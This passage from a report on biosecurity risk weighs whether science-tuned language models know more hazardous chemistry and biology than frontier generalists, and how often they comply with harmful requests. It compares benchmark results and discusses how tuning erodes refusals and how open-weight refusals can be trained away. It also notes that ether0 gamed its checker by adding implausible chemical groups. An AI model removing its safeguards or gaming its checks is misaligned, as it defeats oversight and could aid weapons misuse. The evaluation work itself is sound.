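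For each model, the team sampled ten prompt formats, added a default one, and combined them with ten sets of worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on validation questions and used the best one for the test. If a model's developers recommended a format, as BioMistral's did, the team kept it and searched only over the examples. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the specialist and its base model for each resample. The team counted a win or loss for the specialist only if the middle 95 per cent of those differences excluded zero.

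The table gives the share of comparisons that specialists won, tied or lost against their own bases.

| Test | Setting | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | No examples, forced choice of letter | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples, forced choice of letter | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
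| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge | After further training on each test's own training questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | After further training on each test's own training questions | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Without examples in the prompt, the specialists won 8 of the 89 knowledge comparisons and lost 31. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for making many comparisons, so chance alone would produce about two false wins and two false losses, far too few to explain the 31 losses.

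Most of those losses probably don't reflect lost medical knowledge, though. When the team forced each model to choose the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability, the count became 15 wins and 13 losses. Some specialist models had evidently become worse at giving an answer in the expected form. The forced-choice results matter most here because Li and colleagues scored WMDP the same way. On that measure, medical tuning left the average model's score about the same.

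BioMistral beat Mistral-7B-Instruct on 4 of the 13 knowledge sets without examples in the prompt and on 6 with them, tied on the others and lost on none. No other specialist outperformed its base in both settings. This supports the weak form of the claim in biomedicine, and it fits the idea that 3 billion tokens of papers taught the model some new facts. On clinical notes, however, BioMistral won on one set, tied on three and lost on four. The tuning may have caused forgetting, or the papers may have been poor preparation for hospital notes.

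BioMistral gained knowledge from tuning but still scores below a better general model. Jeong and colleagues point out that Llama-3-8B, with no medical tuning, outscored both BioMistral and a 70-billion-parameter medical model on a public leaderboard of medical exams. They suggest that recent general models may already have been trained on the relevant medical text, perhaps including the papers used to tune specialist models.

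Their further-training results give that explanation some support. They trained each base and each specialist on the practice questions for each test. The specialists then won just over half of the 26 knowledge comparisons and lost none, with an average lead of 1.6 percentage points. Medical tuning had therefore had some lasting benefit, even in models that had looked worse than their bases when simply prompted. But the two specialists built on the newer Llama 3 models won on 50 and 25 per cent of the tests, while three of the four built on Llama 2 won on 75 per cent. The fourth won on none, so the apparent difference between the Llama generations is suggestive at most.

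The 1.6-point figure is small. It is relevant to misuse because anyone can train an open-weight specialist model further, and it is a fairer estimate of what tuning adds than the prompting results, which partly reflect how a model responds rather than what it knows.

Jeong and colleagues then showed that a weaker method would have reversed their conclusion. They chose prompts to suit only the specialist, gave the same prompts to the base model, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. The specialists' win rate on knowledge questions asked without examples rose from 9.0 to 74.2 per cent. With three examples, Clinical-Camel-70B had won no knowledge comparisons, but it won 54.5 per cent when the team optimised the prompt only for it, with the significance test still in place. In their printed example, the two models' preferred formats differ mainly in the symbols around the question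 and answer headings. The team also found that none of the developers of nine medical models had tested for statistical significance in their own evaluations.

### ChemLLM and tests that resemble the training

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ChemLLM, published a comparison that comes close to a matched pair. They used the name InternLM2-Chat-7B for their model after the first, general stage of instruction tuning. The second stage added the 7 million chemistry questions and answers and produced ChemLLM. They report that ChemLLM did significantly better than InternLM2-Chat-7B in chemistry, but they describe no statistical test.

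ChemBench, the chemistry test built by ChemLLM's developers, has 4,100 multiple-choice questions on nine tasks, such as converting chemical names and predicting the products or yields of reactions. The same nine tasks make up much of ChemLLM's training data, with material from many of the same databases. The developers removed questions that appeared in both sets, but ChemLLM had still trained on these tasks and InternLM2-Chat-7B had not. The gain shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn the tasks well, but not how much chemistry ChemLLM learned beyond them.

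ChemLLM also outscored InternLM2-Chat-7B on all four of the developers' broader tests, which is evidence against forgetting. It scored 65.6 on MMLU, 67.2 on C-Eval (a Chinese counterpart to MMLU), 67.2 on school mathematics problems and 76.4 on Chinese school chemistry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working through chemical problems may have improved the model's reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that ChemLLM had more general training than InternLM2-Chat-7B, because its second stage mixed general questions and answers with the chemistry data. A control model given the same extra general training but no chemistry would distinguish the two explanations, but the developers do not report one.

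According to *CHEMSETS*, a standardised comparison of chemistry language models, developers typically test new models only on tasks the models were explicitly trained for, and compare them with models trained on different tasks. Results also depend heavily on prompts and answer formats, and some benchmarks make this worse by requiring special tags around the input or output. *CHEMSETS* combines existing benchmarks with new tasks whose answers a program can check. On this wider set, the chemistry models showed limited ability beyond their training tasks, and recent open-weight general models that reason before answering outperformed them.

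That last result compares different families of models, so it is evidence against the strong form of the claim but does not settle the weak form. The finding about narrow generalisation is relevant to both forms, because a model that has learned to convert chemical names may be no better at answering a weapons-related question.

### Chemistry specialists on laboratory safety

Neither ChemLLM's developers nor Jeong and colleagues tested their pairs on hazardous knowledge. *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It tested 26 general and scientific models on about 70,000 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, including questions on toxicity and laboratory safety. Knowing how to handle a dangerous substance safely overlaps only partly with dual-use knowledge.

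Feng and colleagues did not choose prompts for each model or test for significance, so these comparisons are weaker than the medical ones. Their combined safety ranking mixes knowledge with refusal of harmful requests, so the scores on individual tests are more useful here. Their results include four specialist models, each alongside its base model or a close relative of that base. The table shows chemistry scores from prompts without examples, and the last column gives the share of the gap between the base and GPT-4o that each specialist closed on the safety test.

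| General model | Specialist | Literature questions, general → specialist | Laboratory safety, general → specialist | Share of safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | ChemDFM-13B | 50.58% → 77.24% | 35.86% → 59.92% | 0.49 |
| Llama3-8B | MolInst-Llama3-8B | 78.73% → 74.57% | 67.51% → 67.93% | 0.02 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | SciGLM-6B | 69.37% → 66.17% | 58.65% → 50.63% | −0.30 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | LlaSMol-Mistral-7B | 73.27% → 39.11% | 55.70% → 27.43% | −0.96 |

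For comparison, GPT-4o scored 85.75 per cent on the literature questions and 85.23 on laboratory safety.

ChemDFM's result supports the weak form less strongly than it appears to, although Feng and colleagues cite it as a sign that training on scientific text shows promise. ChemDFM was built on the original LLaMA-13B, while the general model in this row is a chat version of its successor. The gain is also suspiciously broad. ChemDFM beat Llama2-13B-Chat by 27 points on chemistry literature, but also by 29 points on physics literature, 22 on biology and 21 on materials science. Chemistry papers could hardly teach a model that much physics. More likely, Llama2-13B-Chat often failed to give usable answers and ChemDFM, after training on millions of worked instructions, usually succeeded. Some of the chemistry gain may be real, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

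Llama3-8B, a general model from the next generation, also outscored ChemDFM, by 1.5 points on chemistry literature and by nearly 8 on laboratory safety. It is smaller than ChemDFM and had no special chemistry tuning.

LlaSMol appears to have suffered from severe forgetting. After its developers tuned it on instructions about molecules, its scores on literature and laboratory safety fell by about half. Feng and colleagues nonetheless say that it surpassed Mistral-7B-Instruct on remembered chemical knowledge, which they measure by a model's average rank over four tasks. LlaSMol did worse than Mistral on three of them, but its average rank was lifted by the fourth, writing captions for molecules, where it ranked first of all 26 models. Elsewhere they suggest that LlaSMol lagged in scientific memory because it overfitted to its specific instructions, an account that fits the individual scores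 much better. Some of the drop may again be due to unreadable answers, since a score of 27 per cent is close to what a model would get by guessing on four options.

SciGLM's WMDP scores did not show whether it trailed Qwen-2.5-7B because of its base model or its tuning. In this table, it did worse than ChatGLM3-6B on both chemistry tests, and it scored 52 per cent on biology laboratory safety, compared with 67 per cent for ChatGLM3-6B. The safety tests are short, and neither difference is much more than borderline in statistical significance, but SciGLM scored lower on both. Tuning probably did not raise SciGLM's knowledge of hazards, and it may have lowered it.

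### Splitting one gap into its two parts

MolInst-Llama3-8B gives the cleanest worked example, because it and Llama3-8B both handled the tests reasonably well. Its name indicates that its developers tuned it from Llama 3, using a set of instructions about molecules and proteins. GPT-4o, from the same year, can stand for the frontier. On chemical laboratory safety without examples, the share of the gap that tuning closed is

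(67.93 − 67.51) / (85.23 − 67.51) = 0.42 / 17.72 ≈ 0.02.

Tuning closed 0.42 points of a 17.72-point gap, or about 2 per cent. Correcting the scores for guessing would not change that share, because the correction subtracts the same constant from all three scores and divides them by the same number, and both cancel when the share is calculated.

The reported percentages fit a test of 237 questions, so a difference of 0.42 points is one extra right answer. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 4 points, so the data are compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest loss from tuning and don't settle the weak form. The data contradict the strong form, because MolInst scored 17 points below GPT-4o, a gap of more than four standard errors.

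Feng and colleagues also ran the test with three worked examples in the prompt. Llama3-8B rose to 71.75 per cent, MolInst only to 68.93 and GPT-4o to 85.88. The share becomes

(68.93 − 71.75) / (85.88 − 71.75) = −2.82 / 14.13 ≈ −0.20,

so by this measure tuning moved the model away from the frontier by a fifth of the gap. Biology shows the same reversal. MolInst led Llama3-8B by about 1 point on laboratory safety without examples and trailed it by between 2 and 3 points with them. Examples may help a general model more because its tuned counterpart has already learned how to answer such questions, or because tuning made it worse at learning from a prompt. Either way, a tester who used only one of the two settings could report a small gain or a small loss as if it were a property of the model.

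The share of the gap that tuning closes can also depend on which frontier model is used for comparison. On a test of molecular toxicity without examples, Llama3-8B scored 26.83 per cent, the tuned MolInst 33.33 and GPT-4o 37.40, which suggests that tuning closed 62 per cent of the gap. Measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 60.57 per cent, the share falls to 19 per cent. With three examples, Llama3-8B, MolInst and GPT-4o all rose by more than 20 points and finished within 3 points of one another. This suggests that the original scores depended more on handling the answer format than on knowing toxicology.

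None of these studies tested its base and tuned models on WMDP, so any estimate of the effect there is an extrapolation. Jeong and colleagues' medical result, an average gain of 1.6 points after further training, gives a rough sense of scale. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B trailed o4-mini by 14.2 points in biology and 18.1 in chemistry. A 1.6-point gain would close about 11 per cent of the biology gap and 9 per cent of the chemistry gap.

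Tuning could have a larger effect if the corpus included hazardous material that was missing from general models' training data. Developers tuned these models on ordinary papers, databases and exam questions, much of which was probably already in the base models' training data.

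## Molecular tasks on which specialists beat generalists

None of the specialists discussed so far came close to a frontier model on hazardous knowledge. But on some narrower tasks, where the answer is a molecule instead of a fact, a small tuned model has beaten every frontier model its developers tried. The best-documented case is ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released with open weights in June 2025. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) report in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* that it outperformed frontier models, other chemistry models and human experts at designing molecules.

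### Training on answers that a program can check

ether0 began as Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a general open-weight model. Its developers did not give it a further course of reading in chemistry, as ChemDFM's did. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its more successful kinds of answer more likely. With hundreds of thousands of problems, a program has to mark the attempts. Chemistry suits this method because checking a proposed molecule is often much easier than finding one. Software can tell at once whether a molecule has the required formula, for example. The resulting mark, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, is a checkable reward.

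The model writes several answers to each problem. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group,

and training favours answers with a positive advantage. If one answer in four passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all four fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

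ether0 is narrower than its dataset's reported size of 640,730 problems across 375 tasks suggests. Of those tasks, 364 are multiple-choice, mostly about how molecules smell or which receptors they bind to, and they account for only about 2.5 per cent of the problems. Almost all the other problems come from 11 tasks with open answers. These include designing a molecule with given chemical groups, completing a fragment, changing a molecule's solubility, turning a name into a structure, predicting the product of a reaction and proposing a single synthesis step. Under 1 per cent of the problems concern toxicity or hazard labels.

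The checks differ in how much a pass proves. For reaction prediction, the answer must match the recorded product exactly. For solubility, the check relies on another machine-learning model's estimate rather than a measurement. A synthesis step passes if its ingredients can be bought and the Molecular Transformer, an older reaction-prediction program, predicts the right product. That program got only 64.1 per cent of ether0's own reaction test right, so a step that passes might well fail in a laboratory.

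A model can also learn to meet the program's criteria without doing good chemistry. Narayanan and colleagues found that ether0 met some targets by adding implausible chemical groups, so they began rejecting molecules with fragments not found in known compounds. In *MOLRGEN*, Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2026) report that their rewards raised a 128-billion-parameter model's scores for designing molecules but made its proposals somewhat less varied.

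### ether0's lead and its limits

ether0 had the highest accuracy in every open-answer category, ahead of general models such as Claude and OpenAI's o1 and of two chemistry models, ChemDFM and TxGemma. In reaction prediction it reached 70 per cent after training on 46,000 examples. The Molecular Transformer's 64.1 per cent came after training on nearly 480,000. When the FutureHouse team retrained the older program on ether0's smaller set of reactions, it did not exceed 30 per cent.

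The multiple-choice results were closer. ether0 scored 50.1 per cent overall, compared with 52.2 for o1, and beat all the frontier models only when the prompt included an example. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a research hackathon, includes an outside check on 75 of these questions. ether0 solved 25, the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 24, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.

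The claim about human experts is based on the average score of four contractors. They could use a program for drawing molecules but, unlike working chemists, could not search the internet or chemical databases.

ether0's lead over frontier models may also come partly from being trained to produce answers that the marking program accepts. The test problems were new, but they came from the same tasks as the training problems, and the same kind of program marked them. That program's test for implausible fragments was used in both training and evaluation. This is less of a concern in reaction prediction, where an answer passes only if it names the recorded product, so ether0's skill there is probably real.

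ml-jku's *ChemSets Leaderboard*, which ranks models on the *CHEMSETS* tests, shows how far that skill extends. The scores below are average percentages of correct answers over three runs. ChemIQ and SymMolic are two other sets of chemistry problems.

| Model | Parameters | ether0's own tasks | ChemIQ | SymMolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ether0 | 24 billion | 45.9 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 120 billion | 18.9 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
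| Qwen3-Think-235B | 235 billion | 9.2 | 65.5 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 3.7 | 12.2 | 24.9 |
| ChemDFM-13B | 13 billion | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

On its own tasks, ether0 scored more than twice as high as the best general model in the ranking. But on SymMolic, that general model scored more than twenty times as high as ether0, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller general model, scored ten times as high. *LatentChem* (2026) lists ether0 as failing three groups of chemical reasoning problems but scoring 94, 76 and 78 on three others.

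Narayanan and colleagues had warned that ether0 might struggle outside its training tasks. They did not expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures, because it had trained mainly on organic molecules. The intensive training also removed Mistral's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it did not cover using software tools. Some of ether0's very low scores elsewhere may therefore reflect misunderstood instructions rather than ignorance of chemistry.

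### The frontier in 2026

ether0's lead dates from mid-2025. The ml-jku ranking, which its owners mark as outdated, includes no closed model and none released in 2026, so it cannot show whether the lead has lasted on ether0's own tasks. On a related test it has not.

*MolDesignBench* (Jeong, Ko and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 design briefs, half for new molecules and half for improving an existing one. Each brief sets several requirements (7.6 on average), some of which the model must infer from the project description. One in ten briefs is impossible, and the correct response is to say so. On the improvement briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17 per cent of the time without tools and 41 per cent with a set of 17 chemistry tools. ether0 succeeded 2 per cent of the time without tools and 0 per cent with them. Its result with tools is unsurprising given its training. Its result without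 them partly reflects its difficulty with instructions, but a person using ether0 for design work would face that difficulty too.

Even the best general models fail most of these tasks. The top system in *MolDesignBench* succeeded about 43 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the main ranking in *SciDesignBench* (2026), which covers design problems in several sciences, with 29.0 per cent. Scores also vary widely between general models. In *MolQuest* (2026), where models work out a molecule's structure from laboratory spectra, Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.51 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 20 and 30 per cent. These scores cannot be compared with ether0's, because ether0 trained on a similar problem but with different clues.

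Newer specialists have caught up with newer generalists on some tasks. In *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Genentech tuned Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. In their test, a model receives a starting molecule and a target protein and must propose a variant that binds more tightly while staying within limits on properties such as size. A physics-based program estimates the binding. The team ran each model five times on each of 40 proteins, none of which it had used in training. The errors in the table are one standard error.

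| Model | Overall reward | Average score for meeting the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Best tuned version of Qwen 3.6 | 0.623 ± 0.034 | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.542 ± 0.040 | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.505 ± 0.043 | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 before tuning | 0.122 ± 0.039 | 36.2% |

Because the team tested the base model too, the share of the gap that tuning closed is easy to calculate:

(0.623 − 0.122) / (0.542 − 0.122) = 0.501 / 0.420 ≈ 1.19.

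A value above 1 means the tuned model outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, so the strong form of the claim holds for this task. The tuned model's gain over its base is far too large to be chance. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, at about one and a half standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. For binding strength alone, the lead is about one standard error. The overall reward also includes penalties for badly formatted answers and for each use of a tool, which the tuned models had learned to avoid in training. Nobody made the molecules or tested them in a laboratory.

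*FrontierMat* (2026) reports a similar result in materials science, where domain tuning raised another 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.7 to 55.4 per cent on difficult research problems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship model, scored 53.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.9 to 58.4. This is good evidence that the tuned model matched GPT-6 Astra, but not that it outperformed it.

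Other specialists have had mixed success. According to *Chem-R* (2025), a chemistry model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro across a range of molecular and reaction tasks. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026) reports that tuning brought Aspen, a Qwen model, much closer to frontier models but not past them. Claude Opus 4.6 remained the strongest on many of the hardest tasks in that study.

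These studies support the strong form of the claim for particular molecular tasks, at least for a time, and they also complicate the dispute over whether small models lack facts or reasoning ability. ether0 beat general models, including strong reasoners, after extensive practice on tasks that a program could grade. It received no large new body of chemistry papers. The Genentech models gained from the same kind of practice, and they started from a much better base model than SciGLM did.

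### Narrow skill and broad knowledge

ether0's scores are not evidence that it has frontier-level knowledge of weapons. WMDP covers far more than synthesis, and a model learns very little about the rest from practice at turning names into structures. Tuning can also weaken related knowledge, as LlaSMol's laboratory-safety scores suggested. In *ChemEval*, chemistry models tended to do better than general ones on specialised molecular tasks but significantly worse on advanced knowledge questions and on understanding scientific literature.

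ether0's developers name another obstacle, the loss of its ability to hold a conversation over several turns. A novice needs explanations, corrections and help in deciding what to do next, and a model that returns a molecule in response to a precisely worded request provides none of these. This matters whether or not ether0 refuses harmful requests.

A low quiz score does not prove that a specialist is harmless, because a multiple-choice test of facts cannot detect skill at designing molecules. On ether0's own multiple-choice questions, the model looked no better than o1, but it beat o1 in every open-answer category. The two sets covered different chemistry, so the comparison is not clean, but a tester who used only the multiple-choice questions would have missed ether0's main strength. A low WMDP score is therefore somewhat reassuring about a model that helps by explaining things, but much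 less so about one that helps by producing designs.

Skill at one kind of molecular design may also carry over to a harder kind. One version of the Genentech model was trained only on low-compute exercises in adjusting simple molecular properties, yet it scored 0.570 on the protein-binding test, roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could also pair a specialist with a general model, which would handle the conversation and planning and use the specialist only for the molecular work. In that arrangement, ether0's poor conversational ability would matter less.

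How much danger this adds depends on what tools people already have. Chemists had software for predicting reactions and altering molecules long before ether0, and ether0 beat the Molecular Transformer by about 6 percentage points in reaction prediction, so the marginal risk from ether0 itself looks small. The more serious concern is that the method could work as well for a harmful objective as for a medical one, if someone could reliably score the results. None of the studies of ether0, Aspen or the Genentech models tests that possibility, and their results come mostly from computer scores and records of past experiments, not from new molecules made in a laboratory. The results show that a small model can match frontier models at a chosen task, which is a reason to test specialists on the tasks they trained for as well as on general quizzes.

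Some biological models need separate tests. Evo 2 is trained on genome sequences and scores or generates DNA sequences instead of answering questions in prose, so WMDP cannot measure what it can do, and comparisons between ChemLLM and GPT-4 don't apply to it. Galactica was also trained on some DNA and protein sequences, but it is still a language model. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for models like Evo 2, and found that leaving hazardous data out of training did not reliably remove the related predictive ability.

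## Willingness to answer harmful requests

WMDP and the molecular tasks measure a model's knowledge or abilities, but a person with harmful intent also needs the model to answer. Companies that build frontier generalists train them to refuse requests for help with weapons or illegal drugs. If the developers of a specialist skip that training, their model could in practice provide more hazardous information than a generalist with greater knowledge does.

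Let a be the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and c the share of those answers that are correct and complete enough to use. Then

share of requests that yield usable help = a × c.

Two hypothetical models show why both rates matter. The first answers 90 per cent of requests and gets 10 per cent of those answers right. The second answers only 10 per cent of requests but gets 90 per cent of those answers right.

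0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of hazardous requests, with 10 per cent of its answers accurate, and a second answers 10 per cent, with 90 per cent accurate. Both give usable help with 9 per cent of requests, but the first would look nine times as dangerous on a refusal test and the second nine times as dangerous on a knowledge test. If someone retrained both to answer everything, and their accuracy held up on the requests they used to refuse, the first would give usable help with 10 per cent of requests and the second with 90 per cent. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can try to train their refusals away.

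### Policy violations in *SoSBENCH*

Jiang and colleagues wrote 500 requests each for chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They started with substances and concepts that United States, United Nations and other international rules classify as hazardous, inserted them into templates, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the results into more varied requests. They then tested the requests on three small general models and kept only those that drew a harmful answer from at least one. The final set therefore over-represents requests that weakly guarded models will answer, so a violation rate of 0.9 does not mean that a model would answer 90% of all dangerous questions.

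The policy violation rate is the share of replies that GPT-5 marked as breaking the rules. GPT-5's verdicts matched human labels about 85 per cent of the time. Its instructions were to count direct compliance as a violation even if the answer was only partly correct, so the rate is close to a in the formula above and gives little information about c. The mix of requests also makes the test less like WMDP. About 37 per cent ask for written material that someone could misuse, which may need little technical accuracy, and only 0.2 per cent ask for a plain fact.

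The table lists some of the results. ChemDFM appears in a newer version, with 8 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

| Model | Kind | Biology | Chemistry | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B-SLERP | Biomedical specialist | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.915 |
| Zephyr-7B | General, open-weight | 0.930 | 0.750 | 0.903 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, open-weight | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.849 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | Medical specialist | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.752 |
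| Intern-S1 | Science specialist | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General, open-weight | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | Chemistry specialist | 0.550 | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| Llama 4 Scout | General, open-weight | 0.488 | 0.436 | 0.581 |
| GPT-4.1 | General, closed | 0.374 | 0.314 | 0.503 |
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.204 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning | General, closed | 0.056 | 0.158 | 0.106 |

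All six specialists in the study broke the policy more often than any model from OpenAI or Anthropic. But five of the six did so less often than DeepSeek-R1, and ChemDFM's rate was statistically indistinguishable from Llama 4 Scout's. The main difference is between the best-guarded closed models and most of the others, including the specialists and many open general-purpose models.

Jiang and colleagues call BioMistral the most harmful model they evaluated. Their results on model size contradict this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter general reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.948. That high rate doesn't show that the small model knew the most, since the 70-billion-parameter version in the same series, which presumably knows much more, had a lower rate of 0.878.

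The paper offers two explanations for the specialist models' results. Continued training on domain text may erode refusals that the base model had learned, which may have happened with BioMistral. Other developers start from a base model with no safety training and then add too little of their own, which is the paper's explanation for Med-LLaMA. Domain tuning itself is a cause only in the first explanation.

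Testing whether tuning eroded BioMistral's refusals would require running its base model, Mistral 7B Instruct, on the same requests, but the main comparison leaves that model out. The closest to a matched pair are ShiningValiant2, a science-oriented model tuned from Llama 3.1 70B, and the general model Llama 3.3 70B. ShiningValiant2 answered harmful requests at a rate of 0.718, compared with 0.545 for Llama 3.3. The gap is far too large to be due to chance and is consistent with tuning eroding refusals, although Llama 3.3 is a later version than the model ShiningValiant2 was tuned from. The evidence is weaker for BioMistral. Zephyr, a general model of the same size, had nearly the same overall rate and a slightly higher one in biology, so BioMistral's base model may have refused few requests to begin with.

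Training meant to remove hazardous knowledge can reduce how often a model complies with harmful requests, but the effect may be small. Jiang and colleagues applied the WMDP team's unlearning method to Zephyr, and its overall violation rate, the share of requests on which it broke the policy, barely changed, from 0.903 to 0.896. The rate fell from 0.930 to 0.870 in biology and rose slightly in chemistry. Mixtral, a larger general model, had a bigger drop in biology, from 0.792 to 0.572.

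Jiang and colleagues also looked at why some replies were harmless. They asked five models, in a harmless yes-or-no question, whether they had the knowledge to deal with the scientific terms in a request. If a model answered no, the researchers attributed its harmless reply to ignorance. For the vast majority of harmless replies, the model had answered yes. However, the models may be overconfident when judging their own knowledge. The method also covers only the harmless replies, so it can't show how many of the harmful ones were correct.

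### Weapons and drug requests at Oak Ridge

Herron and colleagues tested compliance on the same seven models that they gave WMDP, so their results allow a rough estimate of both rates. They used part of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reported the share of requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs that drew harmful content. The table shows that share beside each model's chance-corrected WMDP score, averaged over biology and chemistry. The last column multiplies the two and is only illustrative.

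| Model | Kind | Harmful answers | WMDP, corrected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciGLM-6B | Specialist | 91.96% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Galactica-120B | Specialist | 56.25% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 14.29% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 3.57% | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Darwin 1.5 | Specialist | 14.29% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| FORGE | Specialist | 69.64% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini | General | 0% | 0.73 | 0 |

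SciGLM ranks first on this crude measure, although it has about half of o4-mini's knowledge of the WMDP material. Of these results, this one gives the most reason to worry about specialist models as their developers released them. A person who simply typed in requests might well have got more hazardous information from SciGLM than from o4-mini.

If the models stopped refusing, though, they would rank by WMDP score, and all three generalists would move ahead of every specialist. This could realistically happen with Llama 4 Scout, since its weights are public. SciGLM leads because of its willingness to answer, and its WMDP score would not stand out among those of small general models.

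The product has three weaknesses. Choosing the right answer on a multiple-choice test is easier than writing correct instructions, so the WMDP score probably overstates c. Unreadable answers lower FORGE's WMDP score at least as much as missing knowledge does, so its product is too low. If HarmBench grading already requires some substance in an answer, the calculation counts knowledge twice.

The HarmBench figures are also imprecise. The percentages appear to come from a set of only 28 requests, which most models answered four times. Claude's 3.57 per cent would then represent a single request, and o4-mini's zero could reflect a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. The differences between SciGLM and the generalists are large enough to remain meaningful despite this imprecision, but the tie between Darwin and Llama 4 Scout is weak evidence that their true rates are equal.

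On requests about cybercrime and computer intrusion, however, the specialist models gave harmful answers less often than the general-purpose ones. The rates were 6.48 per cent for Darwin and 16.67 per cent for Galactica, compared with 40.74 per cent for Claude and 52.78 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Herron and colleagues suggest that Darwin and Galactica may have lacked knowledge of the topic. Limited knowledge could also explain some of Darwin's low rate on chemical and biological requests.

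SciGLM correctly classified 79 per cent of dual-use research scenarios as ethical or unethical, compared with about half by guessing. It still answered almost every harmful request about weapons or drugs.

*SciSafeEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test, had similar results. It contains 31,840 samples from chemistry, biology, medicine and physics, some written in the notations for molecules, proteins and genomes. According to Herron and colleagues' summary, most systems showed limited safety, and general models did better than domain-specific ones. Jiang and colleagues object that many of the test's tasks, such as retrieving or classifying information, carry little hazard. Answering them may be harmless, so a low refusal rate on *SciSafeEval* is weaker evidence of danger than a high rate of harmful answers on *SoSBENCH*.

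### Whether the answers were any good

Compliance rates vary greatly with the test. Llama 4 Scout gave harmful answers to 14 per cent of the HarmBench requests and broke the policy on 58 per cent of those in *SoSBENCH*. It declined only 12.5 per cent of the hazardous questions in *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). A specialist model's rate is therefore informative only when compared with other models' rates on the same test.

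*SciHazard* is more useful here for what it does with the answers. It has 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines, and 600 harmless ones that use the same alarming vocabulary for purposes such as detection or emergency care. Each answer to a hazardous question receives the score

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8.

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. E (executability) rates from 1 to 4 whether someone could act on the answer, and N (net-new risk) rates from 1 to 4 how hard the information would be to find elsewhere. An answer rated 1 on both E and N scores a quarter of H, and one rated 4 on both scores the full H.

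To rate executability, the scoring program retrieves published evidence, draws up a checklist of ten things a workable answer would need, and checks the answer against it. Failing an essential item caps the rating. To rate net-new risk, the program splits the answer into separate claims and searches for each online. It also accounts for how hard it would be to combine the scattered sources.

Li, Xiong and colleagues rated executability and net-new risk separately because experts agreed less when they gave a single overall harm score. Three doctoral researchers assessed each of 173 answers, taking an average of almost an hour and a half per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.57 for the overall score, 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk.

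The team also altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work. The answers' score fell by 27 per cent, but by less than 2 per cent when the same judging model gave a single overall score instead. *SoSBENCH* also depends on one overall verdict, though from a different model with different instructions, so it may also count confident wrong answers as dangerous.

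Three of the 31 systems were built for science. The table shows these three alongside some of the general models, ordered by overall score. The executability and net-new risk columns show averages over only the questions that each system answered.

| System | Kind | Refused, hazardous | Refused, harmless | Executability | Net-new risk | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternAgent | Science | 8.3% | 0.0% | 2.25 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
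| Llama 4 Scout | General | 12.5% | 10.7% | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1.81 |
| S1-VL-32B | Science | 44.6% | 3.3% | 2.23 | 1.93 | 1.48 |
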